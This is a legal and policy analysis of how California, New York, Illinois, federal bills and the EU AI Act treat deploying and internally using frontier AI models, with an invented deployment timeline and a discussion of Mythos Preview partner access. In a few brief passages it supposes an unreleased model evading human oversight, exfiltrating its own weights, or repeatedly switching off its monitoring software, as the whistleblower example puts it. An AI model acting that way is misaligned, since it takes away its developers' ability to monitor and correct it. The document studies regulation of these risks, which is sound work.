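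These duties would apply whether or not the developer deployed anything, and could cover someone who had only taken steps to begin a training run. A developer that kept a powerful system to itself would still have to cooperate with the government. Violating either these duties or the ban on deployment would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill as a way for the government to keep up with a fast-changing technology.

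The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. It was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's definition of deployment almost exactly and limits it to interstate or foreign commerce. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

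Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that deployed a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, could delay the public report until it first deployed the model without those obligations. It would have to send the report to a Commerce Department official by the time the confidential partner got access. The drafters evidently thought that sharing a model with such a partner could count as deployment, because otherwise there would be no report to delay. This is a sensible reading of words nearly identical to those in California's act, though it doesn't bind anyone interpreting that act.

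### An invented timeline

Suppose a large frontier developer called Larkfield finishes a model in early 2027, when all three state laws are in force. Larkfield gives people access to the model in stages.

| Date in 2027 | Who gets access, and why | Is a transparency report due? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Larkfield's 2,000 employees, for coding and research | No |
| 15 February | 300 workers from a staffing firm: 250 rate the model's answers, and 50 use it to handle customers' emails | No for the raters, uncertain for the others |
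| 1 March | A robotics company with the same parent, for its own engineering | Uncertain |
| 15 March | An outside evaluator, for three weeks of safety tests | No |
| 5 April | A bank, which pays to use the model for writing software | Yes |
| 7 June | The general public | Only if Larkfield has substantially modified the model since its last report |

The 250 raters are helping to develop the model, so the exclusion covers them. The 50 people handling emails are doing ordinary business, so the answer depends on whether they are third parties. If Larkfield supervises them like its own staff, it has a good argument that they aren't. If the staffing firm runs the email service as its own operation, the firm is probably a third party using the model, in which case the report is due on 15 February.

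The robotics company wants the model for its own products, so Larkfield cannot rely on the exclusion there either. Larkfield would have to argue that a company in the same group is not a third party. That argument would be stronger in New York and Illinois if the two companies had built the model together, but the robotics company did not help build it.

The exclusion is meant for access like the evaluator's. It might no longer apply if the evaluator kept its account after the tests and began using the model for everyday programming. Larkfield would then have to end the access or publish a report.

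The bank's pilot makes the report due by 5 April. The bank is paying and is putting the model's code into its own systems, so evaluation is at most a secondary purpose. Larkfield might argue that any pilot is an evaluation, since the customer is deciding whether to buy the model and the exclusion isn't limited to safety tests. A free two-week trial on sample tasks, after which the bank sent back a scorecard, might qualify for the exclusion.

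The report may be nine weeks old by the time the public gets the model. If Larkfield kept training the model during those weeks, customers will get an updated report about the version they are using only if the changes count as a substantial modification under Larkfield's own test.

A cautious company would publish on 15 February, seven weeks before the bank's access clearly requires it to. If Larkfield had given access only to employees and the evaluator, it could have used the model for 18 weeks before it had to disclose anything publicly.

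### When Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview

The same problem arose with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, the day it announced the model.

The date partners first got access is less precise. In its announcement, Anthropic said many of them had already been using the model "for several weeks". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, says the company first deployed the model internally, then released it to "a small set of external customers" through a limited research access programme.

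Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic said it had begun testing the model with early access customers. Some outsiders therefore had the model at least 12 days before the system card appeared. They can't have had it more than six weeks before the card, because internal use came first.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. It isn't clear whether any of these 40 had the model before 7 April. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants. In October, the company began moving existing members into a broader programme with several levels of access for security professionals.

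The system card looks like it could serve as a transparency report. It directs readers to a support page, states that the model works in many languages but produces only text, and limits partners to defensive cybersecurity. It also summarises Anthropic's risk assessments and the role of outside testers. A report published on 7 April was on time for organisations that first received the model that day.

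California law is harder to apply to the earlier partners. The public learned about the model through a data leak in late March, so Anthropic presumably hadn't published a report on it by then. The report was late if those partners already had the model for use, but it wasn't due yet if they had it primarily for evaluation.

### Were the partners evaluating the model or using it?

There is some evidence that partners had access to the model in order to evaluate it. Anthropic called the arrangement a research preview and said in March that customers were testing the model. It asked partners to share what they learned and promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons and the flaws fixed. Any careful company would also start by checking whether the new tool worked. A security team might run the model on old code with known flaws and count how many it found, which would clearly be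 an evaluation.

But the main purpose Anthropic described was for partners to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A company that scans its code to find weaknesses is using the model as a tool to evaluate the code. It may also learn something about the model, but that is not its main aim.

The scale of the work supports this reading. By June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and finding and repairing thousands of flaws is productive work. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and set later prices at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Payment alone would not prove that the partners were using the model, since a developer can charge for a trial or pay for an evaluation.

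Anthropic also treated the partners and the outside evaluators as different groups. It gave the evaluators, including government organisations, the model to examine risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. It described the partners' access separately, as a release that would prioritise the model's use for cyber defence.

From 7 April, the partners were almost certainly using the model, and Anthropic had deployed it. The weeks before are harder to judge because the public documents contain little about them. In its announcement, Anthropic describes partners as "using" the model during that time, which suggests deployment, but in its March statement it described them as testing it. Their agreements with Anthropic and records of what they did with the model could settle the question. Without those, use seems more likely than testing, but the evidence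 isn't strong enough to show that Anthropic broke the law.

A similar argument arose over Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a LessWrong forum post, argued that Anthropic had probably missed the deadline for this. Anthropic seemed to treat Mythos as publicly deployed on 7 April, when about 40 additional organisations were involved. The writer saw no principled reason why access for those organisations should count when earlier access for the launch partners did not.

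One commenter replied that a public deployment naturally means one the general public can use, which had not happened on either date. That defence is reasonable under the policy but would fail under California's act, where giving a single third party access can count as deployment. Anthropic would instead have to rely on the exclusion for evaluation and show that it did not give the partners the model mainly to find flaws in their software.

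## How EU law treats models used only by their developer

California's law does not count in-house use of a model as "deploying" it. The EU's AI Act is less clear. Either of two events can bring a company under the Act, and one of them expressly includes the company's own use of an AI system. But the duties that matter most for frontier developers concern AI models. Whether those duties apply to a model used only by its developer depends on how the rules for systems and models fit together, and no court has ruled on the question.

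### Placing on the market and putting into service

A company places a model or system on the EU market when it first supplies it there in the course of business for others to distribute or use, even if free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the usual ways of doing this, such as offering a model for download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot.

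Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to someone else or for its "own use in the Union", so it can do this without having a customer.

The Act treats a model as one component of a system. The other components, such as an interface and software tools, let people use the model or let the model act. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it lists only placing on the market.

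Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Treating internal models differently makes sense for these basic duties, because when only the developer uses a model, there are no such companies to inform.

It makes less sense for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Some of the systemic risks arise inside the company. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, so any frontier model under those laws is well above the EU threshold.

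The strictest EU rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. They probably don't cover using an agent to write code or run experiments. Internal use therefore matters legally mainly if it can also trigger the duties for models.

### Pistillo's argument that internal use counts

The most detailed case for this comes from Matteo Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), which updates Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Suppose a Californian company lets engineers in its Paris office use an unreleased coding agent. Pistillo's argument would then go like this:

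1. The agent is an AI system. The definition in Article 3(1) makes no distinction between systems for staff and systems for customers.
2. By giving the agent to its Paris engineers, the company supplies it for its own use in the Union. Under Article 3(11), it has put the agent into service.
3. Article 2(1)(a) therefore brings the agent under the Act, even though the company is American.
4. The agent contains a general-purpose model that the company developed. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
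5. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply.

The first three steps are fairly strong, because the words "own use" would otherwise have little effect. Few serious uses would be excluded at the fourth step for lack of a system. A model needs access to code, computing power and other tools before it can do much research. The European Commission likewise advises that an AI agent will typically be a system, since it usually has some kind of interface.

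The fourth step is the most open to challenge because it rests on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. A recital can help courts interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a generous reading of another recital, on research. Article 2(1)(a) requires a model to be on the market, so a company could use the same rule to argue that a model used only in its Paris office is not covered. Pistillo thinks Recital 97 only clarifies what the articles mean by placing a model on the market.

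Pistillo also considers an argument that does not depend on the system. A 2023 EU regulation on deforestation defines supply "in the course of a commercial activity" to include supply for use in a trader's own business. If the same meaning applied here, a company could place a model on the market simply by using it in its own business. He finds this argument less persuasive, partly because it would erase most of the difference between the two triggers.

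Pistillo's last argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it could regulate in-house tools built on weak, specialised models while leaving out the most capable models. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the legislature chose lighter rules for models than for systems, and Pistillo acknowledges that this is possible.

### The exception for purely internal processes

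Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also exempts a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The European Commission has described this exception in two ways. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the Code of Practice was final, adds a third condition, that the model must not have systemic risk. On that reading, a frontier developer could never use the exception.

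The Commission's later guidelines do not repeat the third condition. One example they give of placing a model on the market is using it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support his broader reading but quotes only the words "internal processes", which makes the example look broader than it is. However, it is one example in a list, so other internal uses might count too.

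If the exception is available to frontier developers, its scope depends largely on what "essential" means. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, which suggests that the company's products depend on Claude. But Anthropic could argue that its engineers or an older model could have written the same code. A model that only runs experiments for a product two years away is less closely connected to anything the company sells now.

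The Commission's earlier reading seems better, because the sentence about systemic risk comes straight after the exception and would add little if it did not limit the exception. A company could still argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply once a model is on the market in the ordinary sense.

### The research exemptions

A company that uses a model to do AI research can also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts a system or model built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose".

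Pistillo thinks the words "specifically" and "sole" limit the AI Act's scientific research exemption to custom-built research tools. A general-purpose model that also writes product code, helps the legal department or later goes on sale has other purposes. Recital 25 supports this reading, because under it the Act still covers any other AI system used for research and development.

Pistillo also doubts that improving AI products counts as "scientific" research. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the company puts the result into service or on the market. The Act defines neither kind of research, so he looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which has a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops products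 or scales up their manufacture.

By analogy, scientific AI research might include training a model to have a hidden flaw in order to study it, or working out how a neural network reaches its answers. Research on using the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the broad concept of scientific research in EU data protection law includes technological development and privately funded work. A general discovery about how networks learn may also be used in the next product. Even so, a company that uses a frontier model to build its commercial successor would struggle to show that science was the model's only purpose. Kwon and Casper agree that such work should not qualify.

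A company might have more success claiming the exemption if it builds a special research system around a general-purpose model. Because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, Pistillo thinks such a system could be exempt even if the model inside it is not. Exempting the system might defeat his own argument in such cases, since Recital 97 applies to the model through the system.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this covers work done on the model but not work the model does. If a company uses Model A to write training code for Model B, the exemption can cover the development of B, but A is already in use. And because the exemption ends once a company puts a system into service, it cannot settle whether internal use counts as putting a system into service.

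The same activity can be both testing and use. According to a system card that Pistillo cites, Anthropic gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use and evaluation during late-stage training, and more people began using them over time. Article 2(8) might cover the start of this period but not the end, and nothing in the Act specifies when it stops applying.

Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used only for those purposes. A model that drafts contracts for the company would not qualify, but one that only helps researchers might.

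### Who could settle these questions

The European Commission's guidelines show how it will enforce the Act, but its *General FAQ* confirms that they are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also leave each case to an individual assessment.

Neither the Court nor the Commission has settled whether Recital 97 extends the AI Act to a model that only staff use, or how far AI research counts as scientific. It is also unclear what "in the Union" means for software. Pistillo leaves open how courts would treat a model that engineers use in Paris but that runs on a server in Oregon. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both research exemptions. As of December 2026, the Commission does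 not appear to have published any.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies can show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code adds detail to the Act's duties but does not widen the Act's scope, so it is relevant to an internal model only if the Act already covers that model.

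For models the Act covers, the Code's duties start early in development. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. They must evaluate the model again after certain changes, such as changes to the computing power behind it or the tools it can use. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue developing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. However, Measure 4.1 lets each company define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Kwon and Casper worry that companies could treat their own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer precautions.

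The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on vast amounts of data. Later development by the company produces new versions of that model rather than new models. So if a company already sells a model in the EU, a helpful-only version that only its staff can use should count as part of the same model, and the duties should cover both. A new pre-training run produces a new model, and it is again open to argument whether the duties apply.

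When signatories place a model on the market, they must give the AI Office a Model Report, the most detailed document the office receives. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company that used a model internally for five months before selling it must therefore give some account of those months. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what information this account should contain.

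Measure 7.3 could reveal a little about models the company never sells. It requires a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the reported model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. If an unreleased model will do much of that work, the report should mention it in some form. But a sentence about "internal coding agents" might be enough, and the AI Office would learn nothing from it about what those agents can do.

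Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update a Model Report once they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their earlier case for the model's safety. More computing power for each answer or access to new tools could be such a change. Kwon and Casper see a weakness in leaving this judgment to the company. Staff might give a model a new tool every week, and the company might consider each addition too minor to report. The measure also doesn't cover internal use before the first Model Report, because there is nothing to update yet.

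Signatories must also report serious incidents, and Measure 9.3 sets the timetable. The AI Office considers that the underlying duty in the Act covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. The duty also covers incidents in which a model directly or indirectly causes serious harm, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. Kwon and Casper read the duty as applying even to a model that the company never releases. That is right if the Act covers the model. Otherwise, a company could lose control of the model without having to report it to the AI Office under these rules.

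### What the AI Office would receive

The AI Office may learn of a model long before it receives any Model Report. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. The notice need reveal little beyond the estimated amount of computing, to two significant figures, and how the company worked it out.

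The table lists what a company that has signed the Code would send about a new model with systemic risk. The middle column applies if internal use does not place a model on the market, and the last column applies if it does.

| How the developer uses the model | Narrow reading | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU, and never sells it | Probably nothing specific to the model | An early notice, a Model Report when internal use begins, updates and serious incidents |
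| In the EU for five months, then sells it there | An early notice, serious incidents, and a Model Report at the time of sale | The same, but with the Model Report five months earlier |
| Only outside the EU, and never sells it in the EU | Probably nothing specific to the model | Probably nothing specific to the model |

Under the narrow reading, if a company never sells a model, the AI Office receives only the company's general safety framework and any passing mention of the model in its reports on others. The AI Office might not even get the early notice, because the Commission describes the duties that apply during development as covering models intended for the market. Anthropic says it never intends to release exploratory models such as Model 2, and a company in that position could argue that it had nothing to notify.

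Kwon and Casper also expect regulators to receive only the framework and incident reports for internal models, because the Code ties Model Reports to market placement. This seems inconsistent with their view that Recital 97 brings most internal models into scope. If the recital treats internal use as market placement, internal use should also trigger a Model Report.

A company that plans to sell its model in the EU has a much weaker case for staying silent about it. Under either reading, it must notify the Commission early, and the Commission expects to begin discussions with providers during development. The Commission also interprets Article 55, which requires providers to reduce risks arising from a model's development, as applying before sale despite the exemption in Article 2(8). The AI Office could therefore know about the model and ask about it during those five months, although it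 wouldn't have the full report yet.

Use outside the EU is the clearest gap. If only employees in California use a model, the company has not supplied it for use in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers of systems whose output people use in the EU, and Pistillo suggests that sharing research results with European staff could count. But that provision concerns the system, which the company still hasn't put into service in the EU, so Recital 97 does not clearly extend the model duties to the model inside it. A company that wanted to avoid those duties could bar its European offices from using the model.

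Sharing the model with partners abroad is riskier for such a company. If an American partner builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission also treats the model as placed on the EU market. The developer is then responsible as the model's provider, unless it clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the model duties for the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

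The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has changed some of the Act's other dates. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new starting dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. In June, Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) described the changes as still awaiting formal steps. The extensions concern high-risk systems, so they do not postpone the duties on models.

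The Commission can make little use of its new powers over a model it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper note that a regulator needs to know what to ask for, and from whom. The right companies are easy to identify, because only a handful build models this advanced and most already deal with the AI Office over products they sell. The AI Office could ask each company whether its European staff use any unreleased model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company that took the narrow view of the Act might refuse to answer, and a fine for refusing could finally bring the question of the Act's scope before the Court.

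## US duties that do cover internal use

California, New York and Illinois tie their main public report to deployment, but all three also place duties on large frontier developers that apply to internal use. In California, these companies must already publish an account of how they manage the risks of internal use, follow that account, and regularly send a state agency a summary of any assessment they make of those risks. Such duties are easy to miss in short descriptions of the laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), for example, introduces the three laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

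California nearly made more of this public. An earlier version of its bill would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for models that developers used internally. By September 2025, lawmakers had replaced this with confidential summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. The legislature therefore considered internal use and decided against public disclosure. Kwon and Casper attribute the weak coverage of internal use to assumptions that lawmakers inherited from product regulation, which may still be true in general.

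### What the published framework has to cover

Section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's act lists ten subjects that a frontier AI framework must cover. Three of them deal directly with models that nobody outside the company may have seen:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" (paragraph 4)
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models against people inside and outside the company (paragraph 7)
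- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight (paragraph 10)

Paragraph 7 addresses theft, and paragraph 10 addresses sabotage. The framework need not cover research that moves too fast for outsiders to follow, or exclusive control by a few people, unless either could lead to a catastrophic risk. By definition, that risk must involve a single incident, so a gradual loss of outside oversight would not qualify.

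A company with enough revenue needs a framework as soon as it starts training its first frontier model, before any release, and must follow what it has published. If the company promised in its framework that a security team would test every new model before more than 100 employees could use it, skipping the test would break California law, even if nobody outside the company knew that the model existed.

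But the act doesn't require the company to promise that test. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it could write that senior staff decide case by case. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is a little more demanding. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, so a New York official would have better grounds for rejecting a vague framework.

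A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public version may be out of date for most of a six-week period of internal use.

### When internal use becomes "extensive"

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how American and European rules treat internal use:

- The rules are unclear about which internal uses they cover.
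- Companies assess their models at fixed points, although internal models keep changing.
- Regulators depend on the companies for almost everything they know about internal models.

The word "extensively" is one example of unclear coverage. California and New York don't define it, and neither does Illinois, which copies the phrase. It could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its work.

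Measuring internal use by headcount can give the opposite result from measuring it by computing power. For example, a company with 3,000 employees might give a new model to 150 researchers, who run thousands of copies of it day and night. Only 5% of the staff would have access, but the model may use more computing power than any other in the company.

The word "extensive" appears only in paragraph 4, on the decision to start using a model widely. The paragraphs on security and on managing the risks of internal use have no such threshold, and neither does the duty to send summaries. Kwon and Casper therefore overstate the word's importance when they treat "extensive" use as the threshold at which obligations begin. A company that denied its use was extensive would avoid only the review at the time of that decision. That review still matters, because no other part of the framework has to describe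 a check before a model is widely used in the company.

It isn't clear whether any company has defined the phrase in its published framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the California law, covers sabotage and loss of control, the dangers most closely connected with internal use, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also sets capability levels for judging models against these risks. METR (2025) hosts the text of a safety and security framework that has a separate section on "internal use risk reports".

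Company practice offers another clue. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before internal use and began with limited use of Model 2, which suggests that it treats wider access as a separate decision. But neither case shows how much use Anthropic would consider extensive. New York's AI office could settle the question in that state by making a rule.

### The summaries sent to the state

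Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. Kwon and Casper call these summaries quarterly, which leaves out the second option. A company could try to justify filing twice a year, and the act doesn't require the office to approve the schedule.

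The word "any" matters more than the schedule because a company must summarize the assessments it has made, but section 22757.12(d) does not require it to make one. The company's framework partly fills this gap. If a company commits in its framework to an assessment before each new model goes into wide internal use, it has to carry out that assessment and then summarize it. The office receives less from companies with weaker commitments.

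The act doesn't require a company to file a notice when it has nothing to report. If three months pass without a filing, the office can't easily tell whether the company assessed nothing, forgot to file, or chose a longer schedule without telling the office.

The act also does not specify what a summary must contain. A company does not have to send test results, descriptions of its methods or logs of what its models did, and the act gives the office no express power to demand them. The act requires the office to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but not the summaries. New York and Illinois have the same omission.

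The act forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in its summaries, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A breach would be difficult to prove, though, because the officials who read a summary have no independent source to compare it with.

### Six weeks of use and a 13-week cycle

Some models are used internally for much less than the three months between filings. Suppose a company files every 13 weeks, uses a new model internally for six weeks before releasing it, and is equally likely to start using it at any point in the filing cycle.

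A filing date falls within the six weeks only if use begins less than six weeks before that date. Use could begin in any of 13 weeks, and six of them meet this condition, so the chance is 6/13, or about 46%. In the other 54% of cases, the company would release the model before its next summary was due.

For other periods, the probability is likewise the length of internal use divided by the length of the filing cycle, capped at 1.

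| Length of internal use | Filing every 13 weeks | Filing every 26 weeks | Filing once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 13 weeks | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 weeks | 100% | 77% | 38% |

Anthropic's filing schedule, which is not public, determines whether a summary was due between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement six weeks later, on 7 April 2026. If Anthropic filed at the end of March, a summary was due five weeks into that period. If it filed at the end of January and April, the next summary was due about three weeks after the announcement.

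The calculation assumes a random start date, but companies know their filing dates and could plan around them. It also counts a filing date as a success even if the company has not finished an assessment to summarize. But a company that assesses a model before anyone uses it might tell the office earlier than the table suggests.

Missing a date only delays the summary. If the company releases the model in the meantime, the summary is much less useful because the public transparency report is already out. If the company never releases the model, the office still gets a summary of any assessment within 13 weeks of its completion. The summaries are therefore most useful for models like Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release.

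A summary submitted on time can still be out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February through further training, new tools and new working methods. By March, these small changes may have made it much more capable. Staff can also make several versions of one model for different jobs, and each can change separately after the original assessment. Internal models can change faster because they have no customers, who often want a product to stay the same between versions.

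### Who can read the summaries

A summary may never leave the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or researcher can't obtain one through a records request.

The office must also produce an annual report, beginning on 1 January 2027, but the act requires it to cover only critical safety incidents, so the reports might never include the number of summaries the office has received. The category of critical safety incidents is narrow enough that it left out the OpenAI hack in 2026, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

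The legislature kept these documents secret on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some details, since a summary might reveal weaknesses in a company's monitoring that a thief could exploit. It is a weaker reason for withholding the number of companies that filed, because that number would not help a thief.

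It is less certain whether the office can share a summary with other parts of government. Kwon and Casper think it can. When they discuss the summaries, they write that the office or the Attorney General may transmit "reports" to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

The text of section 22757.13(e) is narrower. It allows them to forward only reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers. The next subsection, on public records, covers both and adds assessments of internal use, so the omission of those assessments from the forwarding power looks deliberate.

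The narrower reading fits the act's text better than Kwon and Casper's, and a cautious official would probably follow it. Their reading still has some support. The act never expressly forbids forwarding a summary, and an official in another agency might count as someone with a need to know. The Attorney General, who enforces the duty to file, has an especially strong claim to see what a company sent.

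New York explicitly allows its AI office to send summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and requires it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Illinois, like California, does not mention the summaries in its provision on forwarding. However, the Illinois General Assembly's text requires both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General to protect reports on internal use, which implies that the Attorney General will have access to them.

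### What companies have filed since January 2026

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers can confidentially submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page does not list the companies that have used the portal or the number of submissions.

A company that had relevant assessments and followed the three-month schedule from 1 January 2026 would have filed about three summaries by early December. There seems to be no public evidence of whether any company did. The public therefore cannot judge from the law's first year whether the summaries are detailed or perfunctory, or whether officials have acted on them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in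 the United States and abroad. Most of the choices that concern internal use are not visible to the public.

Some companies publish risk assessments voluntarily. Anthropic's public risk reports of February and August 2026 both discuss internal models at length. Such a company could probably satisfy the duty by sending the state a summary of what it had already published, and the office would then learn nothing that wasn't already public. The office should learn more from the summaries of companies that publish little.

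### Penalties

If a large frontier developer fails to send a required summary, makes a forbidden false statement or breaks its own framework, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring the case. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

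Large frontier developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of their revenue. If a company missed four summaries in a year and each counted as a separate violation, it would face up to $4 million in California and up to $10 million in New York or Illinois, where the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. These penalties are small for these companies, though a public lawsuit over safety might hurt them more by damaging their reputation.

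The low chance of getting caught is probably a bigger weakness than the size of the fine. In California, one agency receives the summaries and another has the power to sue. If a company quietly skipped an assessment it had promised, both agencies would see little sign of it.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Kwon and Casper think that people inside a company may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California gives some of them strong protection, whether or not the company has released the model.

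The protection applies to a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish these employees for reporting a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, nor may it use a contract to prevent such reports. The listed recipients do not include journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

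Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must update the employee every month and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

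A safety researcher who sees an unreleased model repeatedly switching off the software that monitors it can report the problem to the Attorney General if managers ignore it. An engineer who uses the same model all day to write product code may see the same behavior but probably isn't a covered employee.

California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, still protects the engineer for reporting violations of the law. But the engineer may have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This could happen often, because SB 53 sets few safety standards of its own and a company may commit to very little in its framework.

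Contractors do not get the special protection because lawmakers removed them from the bill before it passed. This matters because contractors can have wide access to models with fewer safeguards, as the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms did. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Safety staff have detailed, enforceable rights, so "illusion" is too strong a word in their case, but the warning is fair for almost everyone else who works with an internal model.

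Illinois protects the same group of employees as California and also lets them report to its emergency management agency. Its whistleblower section omits California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees. New York's act has no whistleblower protection, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

### Registration in New York and Illinois

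From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. Because the duty covers development and operation, a developer that uses a model only in its own Manhattan or Chicago office will have to file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed and charge them a share of the cost of running the scheme. Operating without a statement can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day.

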